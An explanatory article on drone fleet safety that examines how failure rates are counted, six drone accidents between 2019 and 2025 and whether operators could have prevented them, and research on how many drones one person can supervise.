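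Any published failure rate also depends on what the company counts as a failure. The FAA uses "loss of flight" for any flight that a drone can't complete as planned, including one that ends with a parachute landing outside the intended recovery zone. Under SORA, a loss of control includes any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence" and any unplanned emergency termination of a flight. If a fleet flew 100,000 hours with two crashes and 18 unplanned parachute landings, its owner could report one failure per 50,000 hours by counting only the crashes, or one per 5,000 by counting the parachute landings too.

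The unit of a failure rate also matters. If flights last 12 minutes, one failure per 10,000 flights is one per 2,000 hours, which is five times the rate of one per 10,000 hours.

EASA measures safety in deaths partly because deaths almost never go unreported. But they are so rare that a company would wait years to learn anything from them. Parachute landings and near misses happen more often and would provide more evidence of a drone's reliability, but a company can more easily leave them out of its reports, especially if nobody outside the company saw them.

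### More drones, more failures

A failure rate that looks low for one aircraft produces regular failures in a fleet. Suppose each drone fails once per 10,000 hours, and a company flies 100 of them for ten hours a day. The fleet flies 1,000 hours a day, so it has about one failure every ten days. A pilot overseeing one of these drones would go nearly three years between failures on average, while a pilot overseeing 20 would have one about every 50 days.

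If drones fail independently, two failures at once would be very unusual. If each failure takes the pilot five minutes to deal with, the chance that another of the 20 drones fails in that time is about one in 6,000. With one failure every 50 days, two would overlap about once in 800 years. This calculation would not hold if all 20 drones received a faulty software update, because their failures would share a cause. EASA recommends that companies look for such common-cause failures when drones fly as a group, as in a light show.

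The safety target limits deaths per flight hour, not total deaths, so a larger fleet could meet the same target and kill more people. The fleet of 100 drones flies 365,000 hours a year. If it caused exactly one death per million hours, somebody on the ground would die about every three years.

### When an operator makes a flight safer

To prevent a crash, a pilot watching 20 drones would have to see the alert, find the right drone and choose a response in very little time. An object in free fall from Wing's cruising height of 150 feet reaches the ground in about three seconds, though a light aircraft with wings may take longer.

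EASA's sample calculation of how far a drone might stray outside its planned area allows one second for a person to react. That is plausible for a pilot watching one drone with a hand on the controls. A drone flying at 60 miles an hour travels 27 metres in that second, but about 800 metres if the pilot takes 30 seconds to respond. EASA also gives its highest credit for a parachute, a 99 per cent reduction in risk, only if the parachute opens automatically.

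Pilots can help more when a problem develops slowly, such as when a battery drains faster than planned, cloud builds up over the next delivery area, or a light aircraft appears several miles away. But they still have to notice the problem, and some of the Wing pilots in the simulator took minutes to react to bad weather.

How much an operator improves safety therefore depends on what share of the drone's failures a person could correct. Suppose a drone would crash once per 10,000 hours without help, and a person could prevent a fifth of those crashes. A pilot who prevented all of that fifth would improve the rate to one crash per 12,500 hours. A pilot who was busy with other drones and prevented only half of it would improve the rate to about one per 11,100. To cut the rate tenfold, a pilot would have to prevent 90 per cent of all crashes, which is possible only if at least that many are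 preventable.

Operators can also cause accidents. EASA cites a traditional assumption that technical faults account for a tenth of the risk in an operation. At SAIL III, which allows one loss of control per 1,000 hours, the drone and its supporting systems would therefore cause one loss per 10,000 hours. Crew mistakes, bad weather and other operational problems would account for most of the rest. This assumption may not suit a highly automated drone, because software does much of the work in which a crew could make mistakes. For higher-risk flights, SORA includes automatic protection against human error, so that a pilot's wrong command does not push the drone beyond its safe limits.

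## What has gone wrong, and could an operator have prevented it?

Six drone accidents between 2019 and 2025 give some idea of how often a person could have helped. To prevent a crash, an operator needs a sign of trouble, enough time and a command that will work. In three accidents, at least one drone crashed before anyone could have intervened. The crew's setup or decision to launch caused two others. In the remaining one, the operator may have had several minutes to save the second of two drones.

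| Accident | What went wrong | Time to act | Could an attentive operator have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone, Zurich, January 2019 | An electrical fault cut off satellite navigation | 5 seconds | No |
| Delivery drone, Zurich, May 2019 | Vibration upset the flight controls | 24 seconds, with no warning on the screen | No, not with that screen |
| Light show, Melbourne, July 2023 | The wind exceeded the drones' limit | Until launch, then about 35 seconds | Yes, by not launching; perhaps also in flight |
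| Two delivery drones, Oregon, December 2024 | New software gave a wrong height | None for the first drone, 4 minutes for the second | No for the first; unsettled for the second |
| Light show, Orlando, December 2024 | The crew misplaced the show in the software | Until launch | Yes, by checking the setup |
| Two delivery drones, Arizona, October 2025 | A crane stood in their way | Nearly 2 hours for the first drone, 9 minutes for the second | Unsettled for the first; probably for the second |

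### Failures too fast for anyone

In December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 delivery drone in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped a package at a mock house and climbed to 217 feet, where its six propellers stopped and it fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second drone also lost power 183 feet above a taxiway and crashed, according to DroneXL (2025). No one was injured.

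The drones measured their height with lidar, which bounces laser light off the ground. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports that the readings were wrong and the software shut down the motors as if the drones had landed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the wrong height to a recent software update, according to its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

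In free fall, the first drone would have hit the ground in less than four seconds, too soon for an operator to work out what was wrong and restart the motors. A second sensor would have helped more. Amazon's previous model had two metal prongs underneath that worked as landing switches, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). At 217 feet nothing would have been pressing on the prongs, so their signal would have contradicted the lidar.

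Accounts differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported that light rain had interfered with the sensors and that the update had made them more sensitive to it. But the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The difference matters because an operator can ground drones when it rains, but can't detect a software error by checking the weather.

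The second crash is harder to judge. Anyone who saw the first drone fall had four minutes to order the other one to land. That might have saved it, or the same wrong reading might have cut its motors during the descent. The NTSB's one-sentence statement of the cause doesn't show which would have happened.

The two Swiss accidents happened in Zurich, where Swiss Post offered a service carrying blood samples between hospitals and laboratories. Matternet ran the flights with its M2 drones. A flight director in a control room monitored each flight and could send four commands: land on the spot, hold position, resume the mission or return to the start.

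On 25 January 2019, a drone lost satellite navigation just after it crossed the shore of Lake Zurich. Five seconds later, its software stopped the motors and released the parachute, as designed. The drone hit the water at about 4 metres per second and sank, though the blood samples on board survived. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) concluded that the likely cause was a short circuit in a connector with closely spaced pins. According to the STSB's accident report, *Summarischer Bericht*, the flight director's first alert was a message that the parachute had already been released.

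Matternet then fitted its drones with two satellite receivers and a backup power supply, and flights resumed in April, according to Aviation Today (2019).

The five-second limit was a design choice. The drone was still flying steadily when it lost its position, and the STSB later concluded that software, or a pilot who could see the drone, could in principle have landed it under power. The flight director also could not release the parachute by hand, and the STSB doubted that a purely automatic emergency system was a good idea.

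On 9 May, another M2 began to vibrate 47 seconds after takeoff. It pitched back and forth, speeding up and slowing down. The software was using only two of the drone's three motion sensors, so when their readings differed it could not identify which sensor was wrong. After 24 seconds, the difference passed a fixed limit and the software released the parachute, which was the same type that had held in January. This time, a sharp edge on the drone cut the parachute's line, and the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood where a kindergarten group was playing. Two teachers saw the crash from about 50 metres away. Nobody in the group heard the drone's alarm, and no one was injured.

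The cause of the vibration is unknown. The STSB's *Final Report No. 2390* suggests a bird strike or an already damaged propeller as the most likely explanation. It also notes that the data on the flight director's screen showed no sign of the vibration, so the director had no reason to act.

It is unclear whether 24 seconds would have been enough if the pilot had been warned. A pilot could probably send the "land" command in that time while watching one drone, but might not while watching 20. Even with the command, the drone might not have landed safely because it was already swinging so violently. The STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 589* (2023) calls for the drone to try to end the flight in a controlled way before it uses the parachute. Matternet removed the sharp edges, added a second line and a louder alarm, and cut the maximum speed by a fifth.

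### Mistakes before takeoff

The Orlando accident was the most harmful of the six, and its main cause was a setup error. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched 500 drones, each weighing about two pounds, for a holiday show over Lake Eola. About five did not accept their launch data at first. The pilot got all 500 onto the network only about five minutes before showtime and then restarted the whole fleet, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Two drones still had faults, so the crew removed them from the show.

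The layers of drones lifted off unevenly. As they moved towards their first picture, some drones collided and fell, and one flew into the audience. It hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, causing injuries that required open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). About 48 drones, roughly a tenth of the fleet, crashed or disappeared into the lake.

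WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) summarises the NTSB's final findings, published in September 2026. The software had the show's centre about 5 metres from the correct place, so it gave some drones the wrong paths. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. An error of 7 degrees moves a point 150 metres from the pivot by 18 metres, though it may look slight on a laptop map.

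The virtual fence around the show was also wrong. Twelve days earlier, the company had reduced the fence's buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the real launch site.

After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. Pausing it would have taken several steps and left the pilot to bring back hundreds of drones from the middle of their routes, so finishing seemed safer. The remaining drones landed without further trouble. Stopping the show at the first sign of uneven layers might have prevented some collisions, but the NTSB did not give the time between liftoff and the first collision in its preliminary report.

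A second person checking the setup before launch would have had a much better chance of preventing the accident. Sky Elements later proposed having its chief pilot or a deputy verify every step before a show, as well as more time on site and more training.

In Melbourne, the crew knew before launch that the wind was a danger. On 14 July 2023, Australian Traffic Network planned to fly 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in the Docklands district. Each drone weighed 725 grams and could fly in winds of up to 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the pilot in command measured 7 metres per second on the ground and noted that the wind would probably be stronger higher up. The copilot replied that it was only gusting.

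*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2025) describes that evening in detail. The mast of a moored boat blocked the planned route, so the pilot had to move the show in the software and did not know how. Another pilot helped by phone but called back eight minutes late. Moving the show took 18 of the last 30 minutes, though someone familiar with the software could have done it in about five.

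The pilot in command was also dealing with the client and the support crew. This was normally the copilot's job, but the copilot was out of practice. The port had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes, and the show needed ten. The company's new chief executive had travelled to watch. The copilot thought the weather was good enough, and this view was harder to overrule because the copilot was the company's chief remote pilot and outranked the pilot in the company.

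The company's wind plan included the option of sending up a single drone to measure the wind at show height, but neither pilot knew about it. The ATSB concluded that such a flight would very likely have revealed that the show could not go ahead.

Once the drones were up, the crew had another chance to stop. A recent software version had added the wind speed to a corner of the pilot's screen, but neither pilot knew it was there, and no alarm sounded. Twenty seconds after the launch command, while the drones were still above the launch site, the reading was 9.9 metres per second. About 35 seconds later, the drones automatically moved out over the water, where the reading rose to 18.5.

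By that point, 123 drones had errors. All the early errors that investigators could read meant that a drone was out of position, and the software marked such errors blue, for monitoring only. One drone slightly out of position is a minor problem, but more than a hundred at once meant that the wind was too strong for the whole fleet. The crew had to work that out themselves, and the copilot saw drones out of position but did not connect this with the wind.

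The pilot's first order to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. A second order five seconds later reached the fleet, but the motors were too weak to hold position in that wind. Of the 500 drones, 427 went into the harbour, and divers recovered 236 of them.

The pilots told investigators they would have ended the show if they had noticed the reading. It is unclear how many drones that would have saved, because they had no sensors for avoiding each other and ordering them all to return at once would probably have caused many collisions. Cancelling the launch would have saved all of them. The company now has two approved pilots at every show, measures the wind with test flights and has set several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

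In both light shows, the crew was busiest before launch, when they were solving technical problems against a deadline. The number of drones per pilot in flight is a poor measure of that work. A wrong setting is also as easy to enter for 500 drones as for one.

### A warning nine minutes earlier

The best case for an attentive drone operator comes from Tolleson, Arizona, where a crew put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00 a.m. on 1 October 2025. An Amazon MK30 drone hit the crane at 9:49. The crane operator stopped work and was checking the damage when a second MK30 hit it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The NTSB's *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) puts the second collision at about 9:58.

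Two Amazon drones that crashed into a crane in Arizona were reportedly on their way back to the warehouse (Gizmodo's *Amazon Delivery Drones Crash Into a Crane in Arizona, Feds Investigating*). Each drone weighed more than 80 pounds, and wreckage landed in a nearby car park, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*. A battery caught fire, but there were no serious injuries.

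The crane had been standing for nearly two hours before the first collision. That is plenty of time to close a route, but only if someone reports the crane to the operator or the drone detects it. A pilot who supervises from a control room, perhaps without any camera picture, can't be expected to find a new crane unaided, so more careful watching might not have prevented the first collision.

But an order to hold, land elsewhere or stay on the ground could have kept the second drone away from the crane, wherever it was when the first one hit. The MK30 flies at about 67 miles an hour, which is about ten miles in nine minutes, and delivers up to 7.5 miles from its base. The second drone may therefore have been on its way to a customer, on its way back or still on the ground.

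The drone operator would have needed to at least suspect that the first drone had hit something on a route that other drones were using. It is unclear what Amazon's staff knew during those nine minutes. If a drone stops sending data, the operator may suspect a lost link or a battery failure, and neither is an obvious reason to stop the other drones. The crane operator knew about the collision at once but had no control over the drones.

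Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and resumed them a day later, after an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots in the United States, argued that two collisions with the same obstacle within minutes suggested a systemic problem.

### One cause, several drones

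In four of the six accidents, a single cause brought down more than one drone. The causes were a software update in Oregon, a crane in Arizona, a wrong setting in Orlando and wind in Melbourne, where as many as 397 drones were out of position at once.

A failure rate per drone doesn't show whether drones are likely to fail together. In the earlier example, a pilot overseeing 20 drones that fail independently has one failure about every 50 days. If every failure instead has a cause that brings down all 20, the pilot has 20 failures at once about every 1,000 days on average. The rate per drone is the same in both cases, but a pilot who could easily cope with single failures might be helpless when all 20 drones fail at once.

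Common causes also make a second failure much more likely just after the first. Independent failures seldom happen within minutes of each other, but a crane that stays in a flight path is about as dangerous to each later drone as it was to the first.

An operator who cannot save the first drone can still help protect the others, because its loss is a warning that they may be in danger too. This is also a reason to have one person supervise several drones. If two drones have separate operators, one operator may not hear about the other's crash in time. A person watching both would know that a drone had just disappeared and could check whether the next one was heading for the same place.

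But that person would also be busy with the first crash, possibly calling the fire service, when the other drones most needed attention. A company could tell its pilots to pause all flights after any unexplained loss, but this would stop many flights for faults that affect only one drone.

The safety of a pause also depends on how well drones already in the air can carry it out. In Oregon, the fault was in the height reading that the drones used to detect a landing. In Melbourne, the drones received the order to hold position but could not carry it out. A command to the whole fleet is therefore most useful while the drones are still flying normally.

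Fleets can also share a fault that stays hidden until an emergency. The sharp edge that cut the parachute line in Zurich did no harm on ordinary flights, and a flight director could not have detected it from the screen. If several drones with the same weakness had needed their parachutes on the same day, all of the parachutes could have failed.

### What the accident record leaves out

These six accidents can't show what share of all failures an operator could prevent, because successful interventions rarely appear in accident records. If Amazon's operator had noticed the crane at 8:15 and closed the route, there would have been no collision and no NTSB investigation.

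Under the Swiss reporting rules of 2019, companies had to report an incident only if it injured someone, badly damaged or destroyed the drone, or involved a crewed aircraft. A company whose flight director prevented a crash with the "hold" command would usually have had nothing to report. Even the January parachute landing qualified as an accident only because lake water ruined the electronics. The STSB thought the drone would probably have suffered only light damage on land.

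Investigators also don't pursue every case. The NTSB chose not to investigate an incident involving an Amazon drone in Texas, according to FLYING. First accounts can be incomplete. After the Melbourne show, the company told the aviation regulator that all but one of the drones had landed within the show area, according to documents from the Australian Department of Infrastructure. The ATSB later found that at least 11 had crossed the virtual fence. Both statements could be true, since a drone can cross the fence and return, but the company's account made the incident sound less serious.

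The record also mixes ordinary flights with tests that deliberately create hazards or failures. Two of Amazon's drones collided in September 2024 during a test of engine failures. In February 2025, Amazon tested the MK30's contingency landing by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone overhead, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The MK30 suffered substantial damage. A company that tests its drones hard may therefore have more accidents on record than one that does not, even if its daily service is no less safe.

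Accident reports may leave out cases where an operator prevented an accident, which makes operators look less useful than they are. They may also leave out operators' mistakes, such as a needless landing or an override that sends a drone towards an obstacle it then narrowly avoids. Measuring what operators contribute would require companies to publish every pause and override, with the reason for each and an estimate of what the drone would have done without it.

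## How many drones can one person supervise?

There is no single number. In one simulator experiment, pilots watched about 76 delivery drones at a time and showed no sign of overload. In another, pilots had only four firefighting aircraft and still performed worse when they had to avoid other traffic. Much depends on how often each aircraft needs the person's help and how long that help takes. Robotics researchers have built a simple formula from these two quantities.

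### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. A robot works well for a while after a person instructs it, and then its performance declines, perhaps because it has reached a rock and stopped. The time until its performance drops below an acceptable minimum is its neglect time. The time the person then spends putting it right is the interaction time. The estimate is:

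fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 10 minutes before it needs help, and a person takes 30 seconds to help it. During those 10 minutes, the person could help 20 other drones for 30 seconds each and then return to the first. The fan-out is 600 ÷ 30 + 1, or 21 drones.

A fan-out of 21 is an upper limit, because reaching it would require the person to be busy every second and the drones to need help one after another. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots, since the person has to remember what each one was doing. If it rises from 30 seconds to 45, the fan-out falls from 21 to 14.

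A long neglect time doesn't always mean that a robot is performing well. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so a person can leave it alone for longer, but it also gets less done.

### Drones that have to wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that an aircraft spends waiting for help. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a second aircraft with a problem joins a queue. An aircraft also has to wait if the person has lost situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. With waiting time included, the formula becomes:

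fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds for help, the fan-out drops from 21 to 11. If each waits two minutes because nobody has noticed the problem, it drops to 5.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with some flying experience, each supervise four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions. The participants had to revise the aircraft's plans when something unexpected happened. Problems they had not noticed caused 63 per cent of the aircraft's waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

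Including the waiting time cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest in the most automated version, in which the aircraft fired their weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. In another version, the software flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People using it spent so much time perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

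Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the original example, without any waiting, a 70 per cent cap would limit the person to 14 drones.

Research led to a general expectation that people perform worse as they handle more vehicles. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the literature and described a model in which each extra vehicle adds less to the mission than the one before, until adding more makes the result worse.

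### Six Wing pilots and up to 96 drones

The six Wing pilots who were slow to notice bad weather were part of a larger test of this expectation. Adams and colleagues ran the test for Oregon State University with NASA funding. Wing supplied the pilots, the simulator and a room at a training centre.

Each pilot completed two one-hour trials on the same day, supervising simulated deliveries across an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the first trial, three pilots had an average of 27 drones in the air, flying from 10 launch sites, and the other three had 31, from 24 sites. In the second trial, all six pilots had 24 sites and an average of 76 drones, with a maximum of 96. The average for the second trial fell from about 90 in the first week of the experiment to 62 in the second week, and the researchers could not find out why.

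Ten-minute quiet periods alternated with ten-minute periods that each had an event. First one crewed aircraft approached the drones, then two did, and finally the weather turned bad.

The pilots wore a chest strap, an eye tracker, a microphone and muscle sensors on their forearms. An algorithm turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, where below 20 meant underload and 60 or more meant overload. The average was about 29 in all three conditions, and the scores never came near 60. The pilots also rated their own workload on the same scale. Their ratings averaged 24 and 21 for the two groups in the first trial and 18 in the second, when they had more than twice as many drones.

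To test situation awareness, the experimenters asked pilots three questions in every ten-minute period: which aircraft in the outer ring of the traffic display was behaving most erratically, whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and whether the system's operability would change in the next two. Pilots answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly in the first trial and 96 per cent in the second.

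The pilots were less aware when the weather changed than these percentages suggest. In quiet periods, a pilot could answer one question correctly by naming any crewed aircraft on the display, and the correct answer to the other two was usually "no". Most of the wrong answers came after the bad weather report, when "no" was correct only if the pilot had already paused the service. In the first trial, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer about two minutes after the report, and three were still wrong at nearly six minutes. They did better in the second trial, probably because they had seen a similar change earlier that morning or afternoon.

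### A formula that predicted overload

Before the results came in, the researchers had a model of how hard the pilots would work. For n drones, the workload w was:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here a is the workload of supervising one drone, r sets how quickly the workload grows, and ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time n doubles, so going from 40 drones to 80 adds as much work as going from one to two. The researchers chose a logarithm because people can scan a group of objects more efficiently than looking at each one separately. They set r at 0.5 based on earlier projects.

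With that value, 30 drones take 2.7 times as much work as one drone, and 76 take 3.2 times as much, so the workload should rise by about 17 per cent between 30 drones and 76. The researchers' modelling software normally adds the same amount of work for each drone, which would make the increase about 150 per cent.

Once the model included the work of dealing with crewed aircraft, the weather and the experimenters' questions, it predicted an average workload of 78 in the first trial and 92 in the second. Both are well into overload and far above the measured 29. The prediction was worst for the ten minutes with two crewed aircraft, when the model gave 102 and 119 on a scale that ends at 100. The measured averages for those minutes were between 26 and 28. The model counted the two aircraft as separate jobs, but the pilots could follow both on one display.

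Adams and colleagues attribute the error to the limits of the modelling software and a lack of good models for this kind of work. The sensors could also have missed some of the effort, but the pilots' own ratings were even lower than the sensor scores, so the model is the more likely source of the error. The experiment therefore does not support using this formula, with these values, to limit the number of drones per pilot.

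### Did the experiment "debunk" the older theory?

The researchers' claim that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse is broader than their experiment supports.

Every pilot supervised 30 drones in the first trial and 76 in the second. Many said the first trial felt harder because they did not know what to expect. If 76 drones were more work than 30, practice could have hidden the difference. A fairer test would have had half the pilots start with 76.

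One comparison avoids this problem because both groups of pilots had already done one trial. In the second trial, the pilots who had about 90 drones and those who had about 62 had similar workloads. But each group had only three people.

All six pilots also worked for Wing, which would benefit from looser limits. The researchers had calculated that six pilots gave them an 89 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they could easily have missed a smaller one. They did find that workload rose slightly more with the larger number of drones when two crewed aircraft were nearby, though it stayed far below overload.

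The experiment also left out the work that would grow fastest with the number of drones. A Wing pilot can pause the service or order a drone to land immediately, but the researchers excluded the landing command. They explained that pilots rarely use it and that the study was meant to examine monitoring and first reactions. They also designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that pilots would not need to pause. The right response to every event was therefore either to keep watching or to press pause once for the whole fleet.

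A pilot can pause 76 drones as easily as 30, but must decide on landings one drone at a time. At ten seconds per decision, the last of 76 drones would wait more than 12 minutes, and by then it might have finished its delivery or run low on battery.

The researchers respond to the older theory by arguing that autonomy changes the pilot's job. Wing's drones can respond to many unexpected events without help, so the pilot mostly watches the airspace and the weather, which are the same however many drones are flying. In earlier experiments, people often had to do something for each vehicle.

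This is a good explanation of the result, but the fan-out formula leads to the same conclusion. If a drone needs help once in 10,000 hours and the pilot takes five minutes to give it, the fan-out is about 120,000. That figure is too high to use for staffing a delivery service, because the formula covers only the time a pilot spends on individual drones, and Wing's pilots spend most of their time on things that affect all the drones. The experiment is evidence against applying a low limit from older systems to highly automated drones, but it doesn't show that the number of drones stops mattering when many of them need separate decisions.

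*Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research*, an October 2025 summary from Oregon State University, is worded more cautiously and reports that the number of drones and the unexpected events had little effect on performance.

### One person and 100 robots

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has tested supervision on a similar scale with real machines. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two "swarm commanders" at the Fort Campbell army base in November 2021. On most shifts, one commander wore a virtual reality headset and sent small drones and ground robots to search a mock town, sometimes with simulated vehicles added. Rain kept the 11 November shifts indoors, so they used only simulated vehicles. The two commanders worked the last shift together.

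The commanders chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, rather than steering the vehicles themselves. Software could pick suitable vehicles and plan their routes. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and making minor adjustments.

Adams, Hamell and Walker answer yes to the question in their title. An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, and 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Overload occurred on eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest continuous spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, but the commanders still completed their missions.

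Both commanders had helped develop the system, had worked on it since 2017 and used it for several hours a week, so other people might not do as well. The workload scores are also less certain than those from the Wing experiment. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers estimated the visual workload using an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. This is a serious gap because the job is done mainly by looking, and it may have made the scores too low. Stress may also have raised the commanders' heart rates, which would have made some scores too high.

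The number of vehicles does not reliably show when the commanders had too much to do. The table covers nine shifts and leaves out three others in which the number of vehicles changed too much for a useful comparison.

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Share of workload estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 26, all simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, 4.30 p.m. | 26, all simulated | 0% |
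| 18th, 10 a.m. | 27 | 2.3% |
| 17th, 2 p.m. | 31 | 0% |
| 11th, 1 p.m. | 80, all simulated | 0.9% |
| 12th, 8.30 a.m. | 80 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 2.30 p.m. | 94 | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10 a.m. | 91, later 121 | 7.7% |
| 18th, 1.30 p.m. | 140, later 190, for two commanders | 0% for the one measured |

On 11 November, the same commander was overloaded far more often with 26 vehicles than with 80 two hours earlier. Something other than the number of vehicles must have made the difference. The shifts differed in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that fewer vehicles are harder to manage.

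The longest period of overload came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing. The team had restarted the system with just 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to send them commands that did not go through.

The highest score came the day before, in front of visitors. The plan was to launch every vehicle at once, and many got in each other's way. The commander would normally have waited for the vehicles to clear the congestion on their own, but with an audience, the commander stepped in early and issued many extra commands. The commander had reported maximum stress shortly before the shift began.

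Both commanders told the researchers that the work was hard partly because they had to choose vehicles one by one whenever they could not rely on the software to do it. On one shift, a commander had to pick out simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew on the ground. Both also mentioned the difficulty of talking to other team members, especially when one person kept switching between asking for information and giving new orders.

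### Four aircraft over a wildfire

Oregon State University's later wildfire study involved far fewer aircraft but much more radio communication. The university's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulation in which a certified pilot supervised four large uncrewed aircraft that dropped water or fire retardant near Sisters, Oregon. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. An "air boss" coordinated them by radioing instructions to the pilot, who had to answer each one promptly and enter the command.

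The airport had no control tower, so the pilot also had to listen to other crews and keep clear of their aircraft. The air boss could give an instruction while the pilot was changing one aircraft's path to avoid a collision.

The pilots managed four aircraft successfully even in complex situations. They did worse when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when two aircraft entered the area at the same time from distant places. The university's article does not give the number of pilots or the size of the decline, so it is not enough evidence for a limit of four or any other number. Traffic caused trouble for these pilots with four aircraft but almost none for the Wing pilots with 76, probably because the Wing pilots only had to decide whether to pause, while the wildfire pilots had to move individual aircraft and keep up with the radio.

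### What adds more work than another drone

Cummings and Mitchell offer some of the clearest evidence that the number of aircraft is not the main cause of overload. They kept the number at four throughout and raised the number of events that required a new plan from 7 to 13 per session. With more of these events, aircraft spent significantly longer in queues, and problems went unnoticed for longer. A regulator who counted only aircraft would have treated the two sessions as equally demanding.

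Communication is especially hard to manage because the pilot doesn't choose when it arrives. A pilot who looks at a map a few seconds late can still find most of the information there, but may miss a spoken instruction. The Wing experiment largely removed this problem, because its pilots didn't have to talk to launch-site staff as they would on a normal shift, and only had to watch the chat channel. Its results may therefore be too optimistic for a pilot who spends part of the day on the phone to ground crews, customers or the emergency services.

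The size of the area matters for a similar reason. In the Wing simulator, one airport weather report covered every drone. A pilot with the same number of drones spread over five cities would have to follow five reports and five sets of local traffic. Distance also mattered within one city. In the first trial, two crewed aircraft were close enough for pilots to check both together. In the second, the two were far apart, and pilots looked at their screens more often than when there was only one crewed aircraft.

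More launch sites might also add work. In the first trial, the pilots with 24 sites clicked, zoomed and looked things up almost twice as often as those with 10, although they had about the same number of drones. But each group had only three pilots, and some people use their screens much more than others. The number of these actions ranged from 83 in one trial to 548 in another.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase of the Wing study to look at these questions. They would vary the size of the area, how different its parts were and how densely the drones filled it, and they expected each factor to affect the pilots.

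Variety adds work too. Wing's drones are all alike and do the same job, but an inspection fleet may have one drone filming a wall, another charging and a third stopped for an unknown reason. *FleetScape* (2026), a project on supervising drones through a three-dimensional model of the site, is a more demanding test of whether pilots can follow such differences. Five licensed pilots and one experienced unlicensed pilot inspected buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones, sometimes taking manual control. The researchers froze the task and asked why the automation had stopped on particular drones, a kind of question Wing's pilots never had to answer.

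The number of drones may also change during a shift, for example when a colleague hands some over. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues studied such changes with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

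Small changes in the number of drones had little effect on accuracy. But after a small decrease, people tended to rate their workload higher than if they had been watching the smaller number from the start, as though they had not yet recovered from watching more drones. When the number increased by eight or more, people were less accurate than if it had stayed the same. Some described large increases as stressful or said they panicked.

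Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually and using larger changes to clear the leftover workload. Larger changes make sense only when removing drones, because a sudden increase made participants less accurate. The participants were not pilots, and software would normally report a missing drone, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many drones a pilot can handle. It does suggest that a pilot who can manage 20 drones after a gradual build-up may struggle if 12 of them arrive at once. Hunt and colleagues also consider a single maximum for all fleets impractical, because the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the drones' behavior.

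### Too little work

A pilot with a low workload may still miss a problem, because people can lose situation awareness when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded. Cummings and Mitchell point out that it may then take from seconds to minutes to recognise that an aircraft needs help. Their formula counts this delay as waiting time, so boredom reduces the number of aircraft a person can supervise, just as a queue does.

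The Wing pilots were much closer to having too little to do than too much. Their own ratings in the second trial averaged 18, which is in the underload range. The sensor scores fell over the hour, and for the three pilots with 31 drones, the average dropped from 34 in the first quiet period to 25 in the third. The bad weather report appeared just after that third period, so boredom may have contributed to the slow responses, as may the report's plain display.

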